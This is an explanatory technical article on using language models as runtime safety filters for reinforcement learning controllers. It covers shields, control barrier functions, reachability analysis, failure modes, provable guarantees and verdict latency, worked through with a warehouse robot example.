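# Language models as runtime filters on the actions of reinforcement learning controllers

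## What a runtime filter is and where a language model fits in it

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and over many trials shifts toward the actions that bring a higher total. Engineers have applied it to robots, vehicles, trading and traffic lights. A runtime filter is a second component that sits between the program and the machine's motors or switches. It checks each action before the machine carries it out, and can pass, block or replace it. Most filters use geometry and physics, such as distances, speed limits and a model of how the vehicle moves. More recently, researchers have begun using language models as filters, along with vision-language models, which also take images as input.

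### The controller

The learning program is the agent, and everything it acts on is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward *r* and the next state. It chooses actions using a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. In the older terms of control engineering, the environment is the plant and the agent is the controller (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Here "controller" and "policy" both mean the learned program that turns observations into actions.

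The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′, r is the reward function, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came earlier. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time *t* is

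Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A warehouse robot might drive at 1.5 m/s and choose an action ten times a second, travelling 15 cm between actions. Its state is its position, its speed and what its sensors detect around it. Its actions are combinations of steering and speed. It could earn 1 point for each crate it delivers, lose a little for each second that passes, and lose 100 points for a collision. Murphy calculates that with steps of 0.1 seconds, a discount factor of 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds, in which this robot travels 3 metres.

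### Why a trained controller can still act unsafely

The return is an average, so a policy can have a high return despite a rare disaster. Suppose a short cut round a blind corner saves the robot time worth 0.05 points per trip but leads to a collision once in 10,000 trips. If collision penalties average 0.01 points per trip, the best policy under this reward takes the short cut, and a robot that learns to do so has been trained correctly. A large enough penalty would make the short cut a worse choice, but the robot can learn to avoid it only if collisions occur often enough in training for it to learn where they happen.

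A good score is weak evidence of safety. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to cross a slippery grid beside a pool of lava. Without a filter, it reached a reasonable reward but still broke the safety rule throughout training. Some of those violations may have come from exploration, the deliberate trying of new actions. But *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, points out that even an agent that always takes its best-known action is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe ones.

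Other hazards are missing from the reward entirely. *iLLM-TSC* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a traffic-light controller whose reward is the average waiting time of vehicles, so an ambulance counts the same as any other vehicle. Designers could add terms for ambulances and road accidents, but the list of rare events that matter has no obvious end. Our warehouse robot has the same gap. It loses points for hitting things but not for driving through spilled oil and spreading it down the aisle.

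Conditions also change after training. The traffic controller learned from clean data, but on the street some readings are noisy and others are lost. Pang and colleagues model a lost reading as a zero, so a lost queue-length reading looks the same as an empty lane.

Many robots in this field learned by imitating human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement. The most general of their policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a vision-language model and output motions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a similar weakness in these policies. If the demonstrations contain no risky situations, the policy may not learn how to respond to them, and adding a safety instruction in words can have little effect on its motions. A filter works on the proposed action regardless of how the policy learned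 to produce it, so much of what researchers learn about filtering imitation policies should carry over to reinforcement learning controllers. The exception is a controller that keeps training while the filter is in place, because it can adapt to the filter's mistakes.

### Monitor, decision, fallback

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides a filter into three parts. The monitor checks whether a proposed action keeps the system safe. The intervention scheme determines what happens if the action fails that check. The fallback policy is a backup controller that can keep the system safe on its own.

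A simple filter for the warehouse robot brakes when the clear distance ahead gets too short. Suppose the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 m/s every second, so that stopping from full speed takes 0.75 m. The monitor calculates a margin by subtracting from the clear distance those 0.75 m and another 0.15 m for the ground the robot covers before the next check. With 2 m clear, the margin is 1.1 m and the filter lets the action pass. With 0.8 m clear, the margin is −0.1 m and the filter brakes. The robot then stops 5 cm short of the obstacle, which it would have hit if it had braked one step later. As long as the obstacle stands still and the sensors are right, the robot never reaches a position from which it can't stop in time. The formal results on filters rely on the same logic.

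A filter can switch entirely to the fallback at the last safe moment. In principle this interferes least, but Wang and colleagues warn that it can produce jerky motion when the controller keeps driving the system toward the limit. A filter can instead find, at every cycle, the smallest correction that restores safety. Filters built on control barrier functions do this. The function is positive where the system is safe, and the filter limits how fast the function's value may fall. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses a mixed base filter, which monitors the stopping margin and blends the controller's command with a braking command in a fixed ratio when the margin is below a threshold.

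The fallback deserves more attention than it gets. A wheeled robot whose fallback is to stop can block a fire exit or end up in the path of a forklift. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) treats the fallback as a design problem in its own right: executing it naively can create new hazards, so the robot must keep a safe fallback within reach during normal operation. A drone, for example, is safe at rest on the ground, but it still needs a way to get there. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists further practical needs: up-to-date state estimates with accurate error bounds, corrections that the machine can physically perform, and a fallback for when the filter's own computation fails.

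### Before the choice or after it

A filter can act at two moments. Masking comes before the choice: the filter removes the unsafe actions from the menu and the controller picks from what is left. Correction comes after: the controller proposes freely and the filter overrules it where necessary. Krasowski and colleagues express both with a safety function φ(s, a), equal to 1 if the software has verified action *a* as safe in state *s* and 0 otherwise. Masking restricts the controller to actions with φ = 1. Correction lets an action through if φ = 1, and otherwise does one of two things. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need bear no relation to the proposal, such as a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. Projection searches for the safe action nearest to the proposal:

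ã = arg min dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1.

Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions, which exists for steering angles but not for actions like "turn left" and "pick up the crate". Replacement is the cruder method, but it performed best on average over five learning algorithms in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark, which used the tasks of balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone.

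Masking leaves the final choice with the controller, and several common learning algorithms accept a list of forbidden actions, but it requires a verdict on every available action. If the warehouse robot chooses among five steering angles and three speeds, masking needs 15 verdicts per step, or 150 per second, while a filter that checks only the proposed action needs 10 per second. Correction after the choice therefore suits a slow and expensive judge better. Such a filter can veto the proposed action or edit it. After a veto, the fallback takes over or the controller has to choose again. An edit replaces the action with another.

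### Four places for a language model

The most direct arrangement is to have the language model judge each action. At each step, the model receives the warehouse robot's camera image and proposed action with a question such as "is it safe to carry on?", and a "no" triggers the fallback. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) applies this structure to speech instead of motion. One model proposes what to say, for instance in autism therapy at home, and an observer model checks the proposal against written constraints and can block it, redirect it or have it regenerated. Tabbara and colleagues gave eleven vision-language models camera images of robot arms and a rule naming objects to leave undisturbed, then asked whether the state shown was a failure. They want the answers mainly as labels for training a faster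 learned filter, and in their design that filter, rather than the language model, acts at runtime.

A language model used as an editor also proposes the correction. In Pang and colleagues' system, a reinforcement learning agent picks which traffic movements get a green light for the next five seconds. A language model then receives that decision and information the agent lacked, such as an approaching emergency vehicle, and changes the decision if it seems unreasonable. Gross and Spieker (2024) describe a borderline case in *Enhancing RL Safety with Counterfactual LLM Reasoning*. They use verification software to find the states where a trained policy's actions lead to violations, ask a language model for a safer action in each, and force the policy to take that action from then on. The case is borderline because the edits apply when the policy runs, but the language model generates them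 beforehand.

A language model can also write the rule and leave the checking to other software. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) build a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from camera images, then tell a language model what the robot is holding and which objects are nearby. For a cup of water and a laptop, the model returns rules in a fixed format that the cup must never be above the laptop, must move cautiously near it and must not be tilted. Conventional software turns "above the laptop" into a smooth region of space extending upward from the laptop's surface, and a control barrier filter adjusts the arm's joint speeds at every time step to keep the gripper out of that region. The language model does not evaluate individual motions, so its slowness matters far less. The arm's commands came from a human operator or from policies trained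 by imitation, but the filter would treat a reinforcement learner's commands the same way.

Finally, a language model can serve as a chooser. In *From Foresight to Forethought* (2025), an imitation policy produces several candidate plans, a learned world model predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model helps select among the predicted outcomes. *Do What You Say* (2025) works similarly, but scores each predicted outcome by how well it matches the robot's own written plan. Neither method selects for safety as such, although a designer could substitute a criterion that does. A chooser also needs at least one good candidate. If every plan runs into the ladder, the robot will hit it whichever plan the chooser picks, unless the designer adds an option to reject them all.

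All four differ from using a language model only in training, which is a much larger field. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sorts the uses of language models in reinforcement learning into processing information, designing rewards, making decisions and generating simulated worlds or explanations. A language model that writes the reward finishes its work before the warehouse robot makes its first delivery, and nothing then checks the robot's actions before they reach the wheels. A use counts as runtime filtering if some component can stop or change an action at runtime based on the language model's output. That output can be a rule written in advance, provided that a filter enforces it.

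### Why anyone would try it

Some hazards are easy to describe in words but hard to program. Anyone can tell a robot not to carry an open cup of water over a laptop. To program that rule, an engineer needs a detector for cups, a way to tell full ones from empty ones, a list of everything that water damages, and a geometric definition of "over". The rule must also still allow the robot to carry a dry sponge over the laptop. Brunke and colleagues observe that conventional filters rely on constraints that are given in advance and defined in the robot's own coordinates, which in practice often limits them to preventing collisions. Tabbara and colleagues list other hazards that don't reduce naturally to a fixed distance, such as toppling an object indirectly, unsettling a stack, and putting something heavy on something fragile. They also note that the rules differ between users and sites even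 when the task is the same, and a written sentence is easier to change than a program.

In the warehouse, the hazards might be a puddle, a leaning pallet, or a person halfway up a ladder whose feet are above the laser scanner. The appeal of a model trained on a great deal of text and many images is that it has some chance of recognising these hazards without anyone having listed them. Whether current models do this reliably enough is an empirical question.

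### How a filter fails

A miss is an unsafe action or state that the filter lets pass, such as when the robot drives at the ladder and the filter labels this "safe". A false alarm is a safe action or state that the filter treats as unsafe, such as when the robot brakes for a shadow. At ten checks a second, the filter runs 36,000 checks an hour, so a false alarm on one check in a thousand means 36 needless interventions an hour, and few warehouses would keep using such a filter. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors for vision-language-action robots by comparing outcomes with and without the intervention that an alarm triggers, over 1,562 episodes and 128,340 alternative continuations. It found that monitors with good scores on the usual detection and timing measures could still do net harm once it accounted for false alarms, late alarms, the rarity of real failures and the downsides of intervening.

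Coverage is the share of real hazards that the filter's inputs, rules and knowledge allow it to recognise at all. A laser scanner at ankle height cannot detect a shelf that sticks out at chest height, however good its software is. A camera and a language model may greatly widen coverage while making more errors on the hazards they cover, so coverage and error rate need to be measured separately.

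Latency is the time from when the controller proposes an action to when the filter returns a verdict. If the verdict takes 2 seconds, the robot drives 3 metres and the controller proposes another 20 actions in the meantime. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time spent on diagnosis may cause the collision that the diagnosis was meant to prevent. One monitor in that survey responds in under 100 milliseconds, which is fast enough for this robot, but it is a statistical model of what successful runs normally look like, not a language model.

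Sometimes the filter gets no usable verdict, because the network drops or the model returns something the software cannot parse. A fail-open filter then lets the proposed action through, and the robot drives on unchecked at 1.5 m/s. A fail-closed filter blocks the action, and the robot stops where it is, perhaps in front of the forklift. If verdicts take longer than a tenth of a second, this choice comes up at every step, because the designer has to decide what the robot does while it waits.

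The remaining doubt is that a language model's verdict lacks the proof that comes with a shield, a filter that software computes from a model of the environment and a formal safety rule. That proof holds relative to the environment model and the rule. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a trade-off between broad coverage with weak enforcement and strong enforcement over a limited scope, and they say their own observer gives no absolute formal guarantee. Having the language model write the rule recovers part of the guarantee, because the software can enforce that rule rigorously. But if the language model leaves "above the laptop" off its list, the software will enforce the incomplete list and won't stop the cup from passing over the keyboard.

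## What can be proved about a filter, and what is lost when a language model is the judge

A shield has a proof that no controller whose actions it filters can break a stated rule. The proof is a few lines long, but it depends on conditions, and several of them can fail when a language model judges the actions.

### How software computes a shield

A robot on a straight track can move at speed 0, 1 or 2. At each step, it changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by its new speed. A hazard starts at position 5. The robot is at position 2 with speed 2, and its controller proposes to keep that speed. A filter that checks one step ahead predicts that the robot will reach position 4, short of the hazard, and allows the action. On the next step, even if the robot brakes as hard as it can, to speed 1, it reaches position 5.

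A shield keeps the robot out of every state from which a collision is unavoidable, so it refuses the first action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to compute one.

1. An engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The operator G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(position < 5) forbids the hazard for ever. Software turns the formula into an automaton, a small machine that follows the run step by step and enters an error state when a step breaks the rule.
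2. The engineer writes an abstraction of the environment, a finite model that keeps only the features relevant to the rule. It can be coarse, but it must be conservative: anything that can happen in reality must be possible in the abstraction.
3. Software combines the two into a game. The environment player picks what happens next, within the limits of the abstraction, and the system player picks the action. The system wins if the run never reaches the error state.
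4. Software solves the game backwards. It starts with the unsafe states and adds every state from which the environment can force the run into the set, whatever the system does. It repeats this until nothing new turns up. The states left over form the winning region W.
5. In game state *g*, after observation *l*, the shield allows the actions {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}, where δ gives the next game state.

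The track has five positions short of the hazard and three speeds, so there are 15 states. The first backward pass adds one of them, position 4 at speed 2, to the losing set. The second pass adds none, so the other 14 are winning. The shield and the one-step check differ only on the two moves that lead to that losing state, both made at position 2, where the controller either keeps speed 2 or accelerates from speed 1 to 2.

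The proof is by induction. The robot starts in W. Every state in W has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action keeps the robot in W whatever the environment does. So the robot never leaves W, which contains no unsafe states. The proof doesn't depend on the controller, which can be untrained, badly trained or still learning. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then break the rule.

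The computation can produce limits that nobody wrote down. In one example, a 100-litre water tank has an outflow of 0 to 1 litres per second and an inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The valve must hold each setting for three seconds. The game has 602 states, and the resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

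If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won by the system. Without this convention, the environment could win by doing something physically impossible. But taken literally, the convention means that the shield allows every action once the real world departs from the model.

### Shields that accept some risk

Now suppose the robot's brakes sometimes fail. In the worst-case game the environment can make them fail at every step, so every moving state short of the hazard is dangerous and the shield keeps the robot parked. Probabilistic shields exist to avoid this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of taking action *a* in state *s* as

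risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · Pmin(s′, h − 1),

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. P(s, a)(s′) is the probability of reaching s′, and Pmin(s′, h − 1) is the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule in the remaining h − 1 steps. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε.

Suppose the brakes fail one time in 100, leaving the speed unchanged. At position 2 with speed 2, keeping speed has a risk of 100%. Braking has a risk of about 1%, nearly all of it from the brakes failing immediately. With a threshold of 5%, the tool allows braking and refuses keeping speed. With a threshold of 0.5%, it refuses both and falls back on the least unsafe action, which is still braking. So the risk of even a single action can exceed the threshold.

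A threshold on each action's risk also does not limit the total risk. At position 1 with speed 2, keeping speed has a risk of about 2% and braking about 0.02%, so both pass the 5% threshold. If a controller keeps its speed here on 100 separate approaches, and brakes for the rest of each approach, it has roughly an 87% chance of at least one collision. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows that the same problem can occur within a single run. In its example, the rule allows at most a 10% chance of disaster in four steps, which is enough for one use of a risky action B. The shield permits B at every step because the run could always continue safely afterwards, so a controller that takes B every time exceeds the limit.

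This flaw can't be fully fixed. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield can both keep every controller within the limit and leave every safe controller alone. In the paper's example with a 50% limit, a coin toss in effect sends the agent to one of two junctions, each with a safe turning and a fatal one. A controller that would take the fatal turning at only one junction is within the limit, but one that would take it at both is certain to die. The shield observes only the junction that the agent actually reached, so it can't distinguish the two controllers and must either block some safe ones or admit some unsafe ones.

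A shield can achieve the first aim if it gives up the second. Heck and colleagues start from a shield that allows only the safest actions and add choices from past runs one at a time, keeping an addition only if the worst-case risk over everything allowed stays within the limit. In a power-management task with a 1% limit, a common threshold shield let through every action of a reward-seeking agent, which reached the bad state with probability 47.9%. The new shield, built up during operation, kept that probability to 1.0% while allowing 79% of actions, only slightly more than the 77% allowed by the classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk. The new shield answered at least 700 queries a second in their tests, but the method assumes full knowledge of the environment's probabilities.

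### The same idea for continuous motion

The clean result does not hold for real robots, which have continuous positions and speeds. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) notes that computing a filter that blocks only what it must is undecidable in general for such systems, meaning that no algorithm can do it in every case. Designers therefore simplify the dynamics or accept a filter that is more cautious than necessary. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) sorts the resulting filters into three families, each with some counterpart to the winning region.

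Take a control barrier function h(x), with h ≥ 0 marking the safe set, and a machine whose state changes as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u under the control u. The filter finds its smallest correction by solving

u = arg min ‖u′ − u_prop‖², subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u′) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u_prop is the controller's proposed action and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The left side of the constraint is the rate at which h changes. The constraint allows h to fall quickly well inside the safe set but prevents it from falling at the edge.

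For the warehouse robot, which can brake at 1.5 m/s², a suitable function is h = d − v²/3, the clear distance that would remain if the robot braked fully from speed v to a stop. This example uses α(h) = h. At 1.5 m/s with 2 m clear, h is 1.25 m and the constraint requires braking at 0.25 m/s² or more. If the controller proposes to hold its speed, the filter brakes at 0.25 m/s² instead. At the same speed with 3 m clear, the filter lets the controller hold its speed. With 0.75 m clear, h is zero and the filter brakes at the full 1.5 m/s². As long as h is not negative, the constraint never requires more braking than the robot can deliver.

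That last property comes from the choice of h. If an engineer chose h = d, the distance alone, the result would be the continuous version of the one-step check, and the robot could reach the edge of its "safe" set at full speed.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the right function instead of relying on someone to guess it. Wang and colleagues define the value of a state as

V(x) = sup over controls of min over τ ≥ 0 of l(x(τ)),

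where l is the signed distance to the failure region. V is the closest the system ever comes to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The states with V ≥ 0 form the largest safe set there is, so they are the continuous winning region. For the warehouse robot facing a wall, full braking is the safest control and V works out as d − v²/3, the same function as before. For most machines software has to compute V numerically across the whole state space. At 100 grid points per dimension, a car model with five dimensions, like the one that Wang and colleagues use, needs ten billion points. Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, but an approximation error near V = 0 can let the system out of the safe set, so the proof then needs a bound on that error too.

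A predictive filter skips the global computation and plans ahead from the present state. In its standard form it solves

min ‖u₀ − u_prop‖², subject to xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X, uᵢ ∈ U and x_N ∈ S.

F is the model of the machine, X and U are the permitted states and controls, and S is a set of states, such as standing still in a clear spot, in which a backup controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The machine carries out only u₀, the first control in the plan, and the filter plans again at the next step. If the new optimisation fails, the machine can still reach S safely by following the rest of the old plan.

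Jun and Joa leave out the condition on where the plan ends. This matters little in their tests, because their simulated car can stop within one 0.1-second step, but the robot on the track would need that condition. They filtered a combination of four reinforcement learning policies, one for each parking place, and had no collisions in 100 simulated runs, of which 98 or 99 reached a goal depending on the planning horizon. However, a safety guarantee does not ensure that the car reaches a goal. A simpler filter that followed only the highest-rated manoeuvre reached a goal in none of the 50 runs in which a wall blocked the preferred side. In the run they illustrate, the car stopped near the wall and stayed there.

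### The conditions of every guarantee

These proofs all depend on the same five conditions.

The rule must be right. G(position < 5) protects nobody standing at position 3.

The filter's model of the robot's braking must be right, or at least conservative. If the floor is wet and the brakes deliver 1 m/s² instead of 1.5, the robot needs 1.125 m to stop from full speed, and a filter that begins full braking at 0.75 m brakes too late.

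A shield's guarantee holds only if the sensing is right. The code in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* requires the user to supply a translation function that maps each observation to a state of the model, and the shield looks up its answer for that state. If the function puts the robot at position 1 when it is at position 2, the shield gives the correct answer for position 1, which may be wrong for position 2. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that a shield can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

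The fallback policy must work from the robot's current state. According to Wang and colleagues, the system has to start inside a set in which the fallback policy can keep it, and the filter has to reject every action that fails the monitor's test. *Physical AI* adds that the switch must happen early enough to allow for sensing and switching delays, and that the design needs rules for handing control back without repeatedly switching back and forth.

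Finally, a filter must decide in time. Könighofer and colleagues note that it can't halt the environment while it decides. One method they describe computes the shield during operation, using the time between two decisions, but has no worst-case bound on its computing time. They consider this method suitable only where the agent can safely stop and wait.

### A language model as judge

A language model can judge each proposed action itself, or it can only write the rule for a conventional filter.

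| Condition | Language model judges each action | Language model writes the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Right rule | Nobody can read the full rule that the model applies | People and software can inspect the rule, but it may be incomplete |
| Right model | The model predicts consequences in a way that nobody has verified | The engineers' model of the machine still applies |
| Right sensing | One network interprets the image and judges it, so errors are hard to separate | Sensors must locate each object that the rule names |
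| Working fallback | A verdict of "safe" doesn't imply that a safe action will exist next time | Software can check this before it accepts the rule |
| Answer in time | Verdicts often take longer than a control step | The filter runs at full speed, though a new rule may come late |

The most serious loss is the induction. In a shield, "allowed" means that the next state also has an allowed action. A language model's answer of "safe" does not guarantee this. If the robot is at position 2 with three units of clear floor ahead, a model might well answer that it is safe to continue. At position 4, it might correctly answer that continuing is no longer safe. Both answers would be defensible descriptions of the scene, but the robot would still crash because no safe action would be left at position 4.

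To restore the proof, the set of states that the model classifies as safe would have to be closed, meaning that each state has a safe action leading to another state in the set. The toy track has only 35 combinations of state and action, so an engineer could query the model on all of them, record the answers and use software to test whether they form a closed set. The table of answers would then filter the actions, and the language model would only have supplied the rules. This exhaustive check isn't possible with camera images because there is no complete list of states to go through.

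Even the table assumes that the model gives the same answer each time. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, a survey of language models in control systems, stress that identical prompts can produce different outputs. They also report that studies repeatedly find language models handle speeds, positions, deadlines and the order of events poorly, and judging a stopping distance depends almost entirely on these. The error rate of current models on such judgements must be measured, and so must their delay.

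Using a language model as the judge can also remove a guarantee about learning. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, learning algorithms that converge on the best policy in an ordinary Markov decision process still do so behind a shield, provided that the shield's corrections stay fixed. The controller is then learning in a slightly different environment. A language model breaks that condition if its provider updates it during training or if its verdicts depend on the earlier conversation.

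A designer can keep the proof by putting the language model before the shield. The language model may veto actions, the shield checks whatever comes out, and nothing can veto the shield's own fallback. Every action that reaches the motors is still one the shield allows, so the guarantee for the formal rule holds even if the language model answers at random or not at all. False alarms from the language model slow the robot down, but a missed hazard leaves the robot no worse off than with the shield alone. A language model that edits actions after the shield can void the guarantee. Even in the right order, the proof doesn't cover the spilled oil or the person on the ladder, which were the reason for adding a language model, so the evidence for those hazards has to be statistical.

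### A language model as author of the rule

When the language model only writes the rule, engineers remain responsible for four of the five conditions, and the doubt is mainly about the rule. Software can catch some problems with the rule. It can reject a rule that it cannot parse. It can also solve the game to find out whether any safe action exists, and if none does, no shield exists for that rule. It can compare a barrier function with the limits of the brakes and find the h = d mistake, but no such check can show that a rule is missing.

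In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), a language model wrote barrier functions in several mathematical forms for one requirement, that a simulated car stay near the centre of its lane, and a separate probabilistic certificate enforced them. The car followed the same path whichever version the certificate used, so the language model could express a given requirement in several valid ways. But the researchers had fixed the requirement beforehand, so this is no evidence that a model would think of the right requirement by itself.

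A proof can also stop applying when the rules change during operation. Suppose the robot is 1 m from a ladder when the language model adds a rule to stay 2 m away from ladders. The robot is already outside the new safe set, so a proof that assumes it starts in W doesn't apply. The designer has to decide how the robot gets back to the safe set and what it may do on the way.

Heck and colleagues found a subtler version of the problem when they considered updating their probabilistic shield at every step instead of between runs. Each version of the shield was safe by itself, but the sequence could admit unsafe policies, because an update could permit a risk that had to stay excluded for an earlier version to be safe. Their result concerns their own update method, but the same error could occur if a language model keeps revising risk limits during a run. Rewriting rules only between runs, while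 the robot is parked, avoids both problems, but then the rules can't be changed in response to a hazard that appears during a run.

### What remains provable with a language model in the loop

The strongest guarantees apply when the language model is being filtered. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) treats a language model that operates software tools as the controller and the software as its environment. The method builds a filter from logs of past use, without needing known transition probabilities. It then bounds the probability of irreversible harm within a task of limited length, at a chosen confidence level, for every controller that the filter admits. The researchers built one filter from the logs of a scripted agent and tested it with that agent and three open-weight language models. For physical machines,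 *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) proposes a control barrier filter beneath a language-model planner, which requires a sufficiently accurate model of the dynamics. Both proofs work because they assume nothing about the language model's judgement.

An argument that does assume something comes from Du and Chan. They consider a language model that supervises a fast conventional controller by setting its parameters θ, such as target speeds or limits, every few seconds or minutes. They write the model's output as

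θ = θ* + e,

where θ* is the ideal setting and *e* is the error, which stands for hallucination among other faults. They assume that large errors are rare, so that P(‖e‖ > c) ≤ b(c) for some function b. If the controller responds smoothly to its parameters, with constant L, then the error disturbs the machine's control input by at most L‖e‖.

The last ingredient is input-to-state stability, a standard property in control theory. A system has it if its distance from the target state obeys

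‖x(t)‖ ≤ ρ(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(sup ‖w‖),

where *w* is the disturbance, ρ shrinks to zero over time and γ grows with the size of the disturbance. Together these steps give what engineers call practical stability: the machine settles into a region around its target, and the region is larger when the language model's errors are larger. Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because every application has to justify the assumptions afresh.

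The bound on the error is the hard assumption to justify, and it guarantees very little for a filter that passes or blocks actions. Each verdict is either right or wrong, so its error is 0 or 1 and therefore bounded. But one wrong verdict can replace full braking with full speed, so L has to cover that whole difference, and the region into which the robot "settles" may well include the shelf. The argument needs small errors to have small effects, as they do when a model recommends 0.9 m/s instead of 0.8.

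Making errors rare also helps less than it seems, because the stability formula depends on the largest disturbance over the whole run. Suppose the model sets a new speed limit once a second and exceeds the error size c only once in 1,000 times. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one larger error within an hour is about 97%. A bound on the error of a single output must therefore hold with very high probability to be useful over a working day. Errors in a real warehouse probably aren't independent, since a model that misreads a scene once is likely to misread the next frame in the same way.

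It is also unclear where the function b would come from. Du and Chan conclude that no existing method reliably gives the uniform bound on the error that their argument needs. A language model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so its own probabilities don't supply the bound, and exact verification methods for neural networks don't scale to models of this size. The most promising candidate they discuss is conformal prediction, which uses a set of labelled examples to choose a cut-off, so that the model's set of accepted answers includes the right one in, say, 95% of new cases. It needs no knowledge of the model's internals. However, its usual guarantee requires the new cases to resemble the labelled ones statistically, and it holds only on average, so the model can be right in 99% of empty aisles and far less often near ladders. A controller that is still learning makes this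 worse if it drifts toward situations in which the judge tends to err.

Engineers can obtain the bound by construction. If the language model sets the warehouse robot's speed limit, ordinary software can clip the answer to between 0.3 and 1.5 m/s, so no error can exceed 1.2 m/s. Engineers can then check that the braking filter works at every speed in that range, and use the old limit whenever an answer fails to arrive. The resulting proof is sound however the speed limits are chosen, even at random.

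## How long a verdict takes and what the delay costs

The warehouse robot takes an action every tenth of a second. A language model rarely returns a verdict that fast, so the robot has usually moved by the time the verdict arrives.

### Measured response times

In one of the faster results, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on a desktop graphics card to label road scenes as normal or anomalous in about 0.5 seconds each. Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, sent images and questions from a humanoid robot to a model with 11 billion parameters. Answers took 1.69 seconds from a cloud service and 1.60 seconds from a server near the robot. Moving the model closer helped little because generating the text took over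 85% of the time.

Other systems are much slower. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a robot that relied on external services waited 6.0 seconds on average for a verdict, with a range of 2.5 to 25.2 seconds over 125 trials. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), an assembly robot waited about 30 seconds while one model call selected an action and another checked it. Turning off the model's reasoning can cut each check to a few seconds, but the results are less stable.

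Whether such delays matter depends on the machine. Robot arms commonly run at 15 to 30 control steps a second, according to *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026). The simulated cars and drones in this field often decide ten times a second, and the control loops beneath those decisions run at millisecond rates, according to Du and Chan. A traffic-light controller that decides every five seconds has time to wait 1.6 seconds for an answer. In power grids, many operators reset generator output every five minutes and correct it every few seconds, but protective relays must cut off a fault within a fraction of a second. A language model could review the five-minute decisions but is too slow for the relays.

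Timings from a desktop graphics card can understate the delay on a machine that carries its own computer. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that its model needs at least 108 ms on a desktop card and at least 340 ms on an embedded one. Published timings also tend to cover only the model. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured about 51 ms between the camera capturing an image and the computer receiving it, and another 15 ms between a command and the resulting motion. Together, these two delays were slightly longer than the 62 ms the model took to run.

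### How far ahead the robot must detect a hazard

While the robot waits for a verdict it keeps moving, and once the verdict arrives it still has to brake. At speed v, with latency L and braking deceleration b, it must therefore detect a hazard at a distance of at least

D = vL + v²/(2b).

For the warehouse robot, v is 1.5 m/s and b is 1.5 m/s², so the braking term is 0.75 m. A 2-second verdict adds 3 m, for a total of 3.75 m, while a 0.1-second verdict adds 0.15 m, for a total of 0.90 m.

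| Judge | Time per verdict | Actions taken meanwhile | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, desktop card | 0.5 s | 5 | 1.5 m |
| 11-billion-parameter model, nearby server | 1.6 s | 16 | 3.2 m |
| External services, average | 6.0 s | 60 | 9.8 m |
| External services, slowest of 125 trials | 25.2 s | 252 | 38.5 m |

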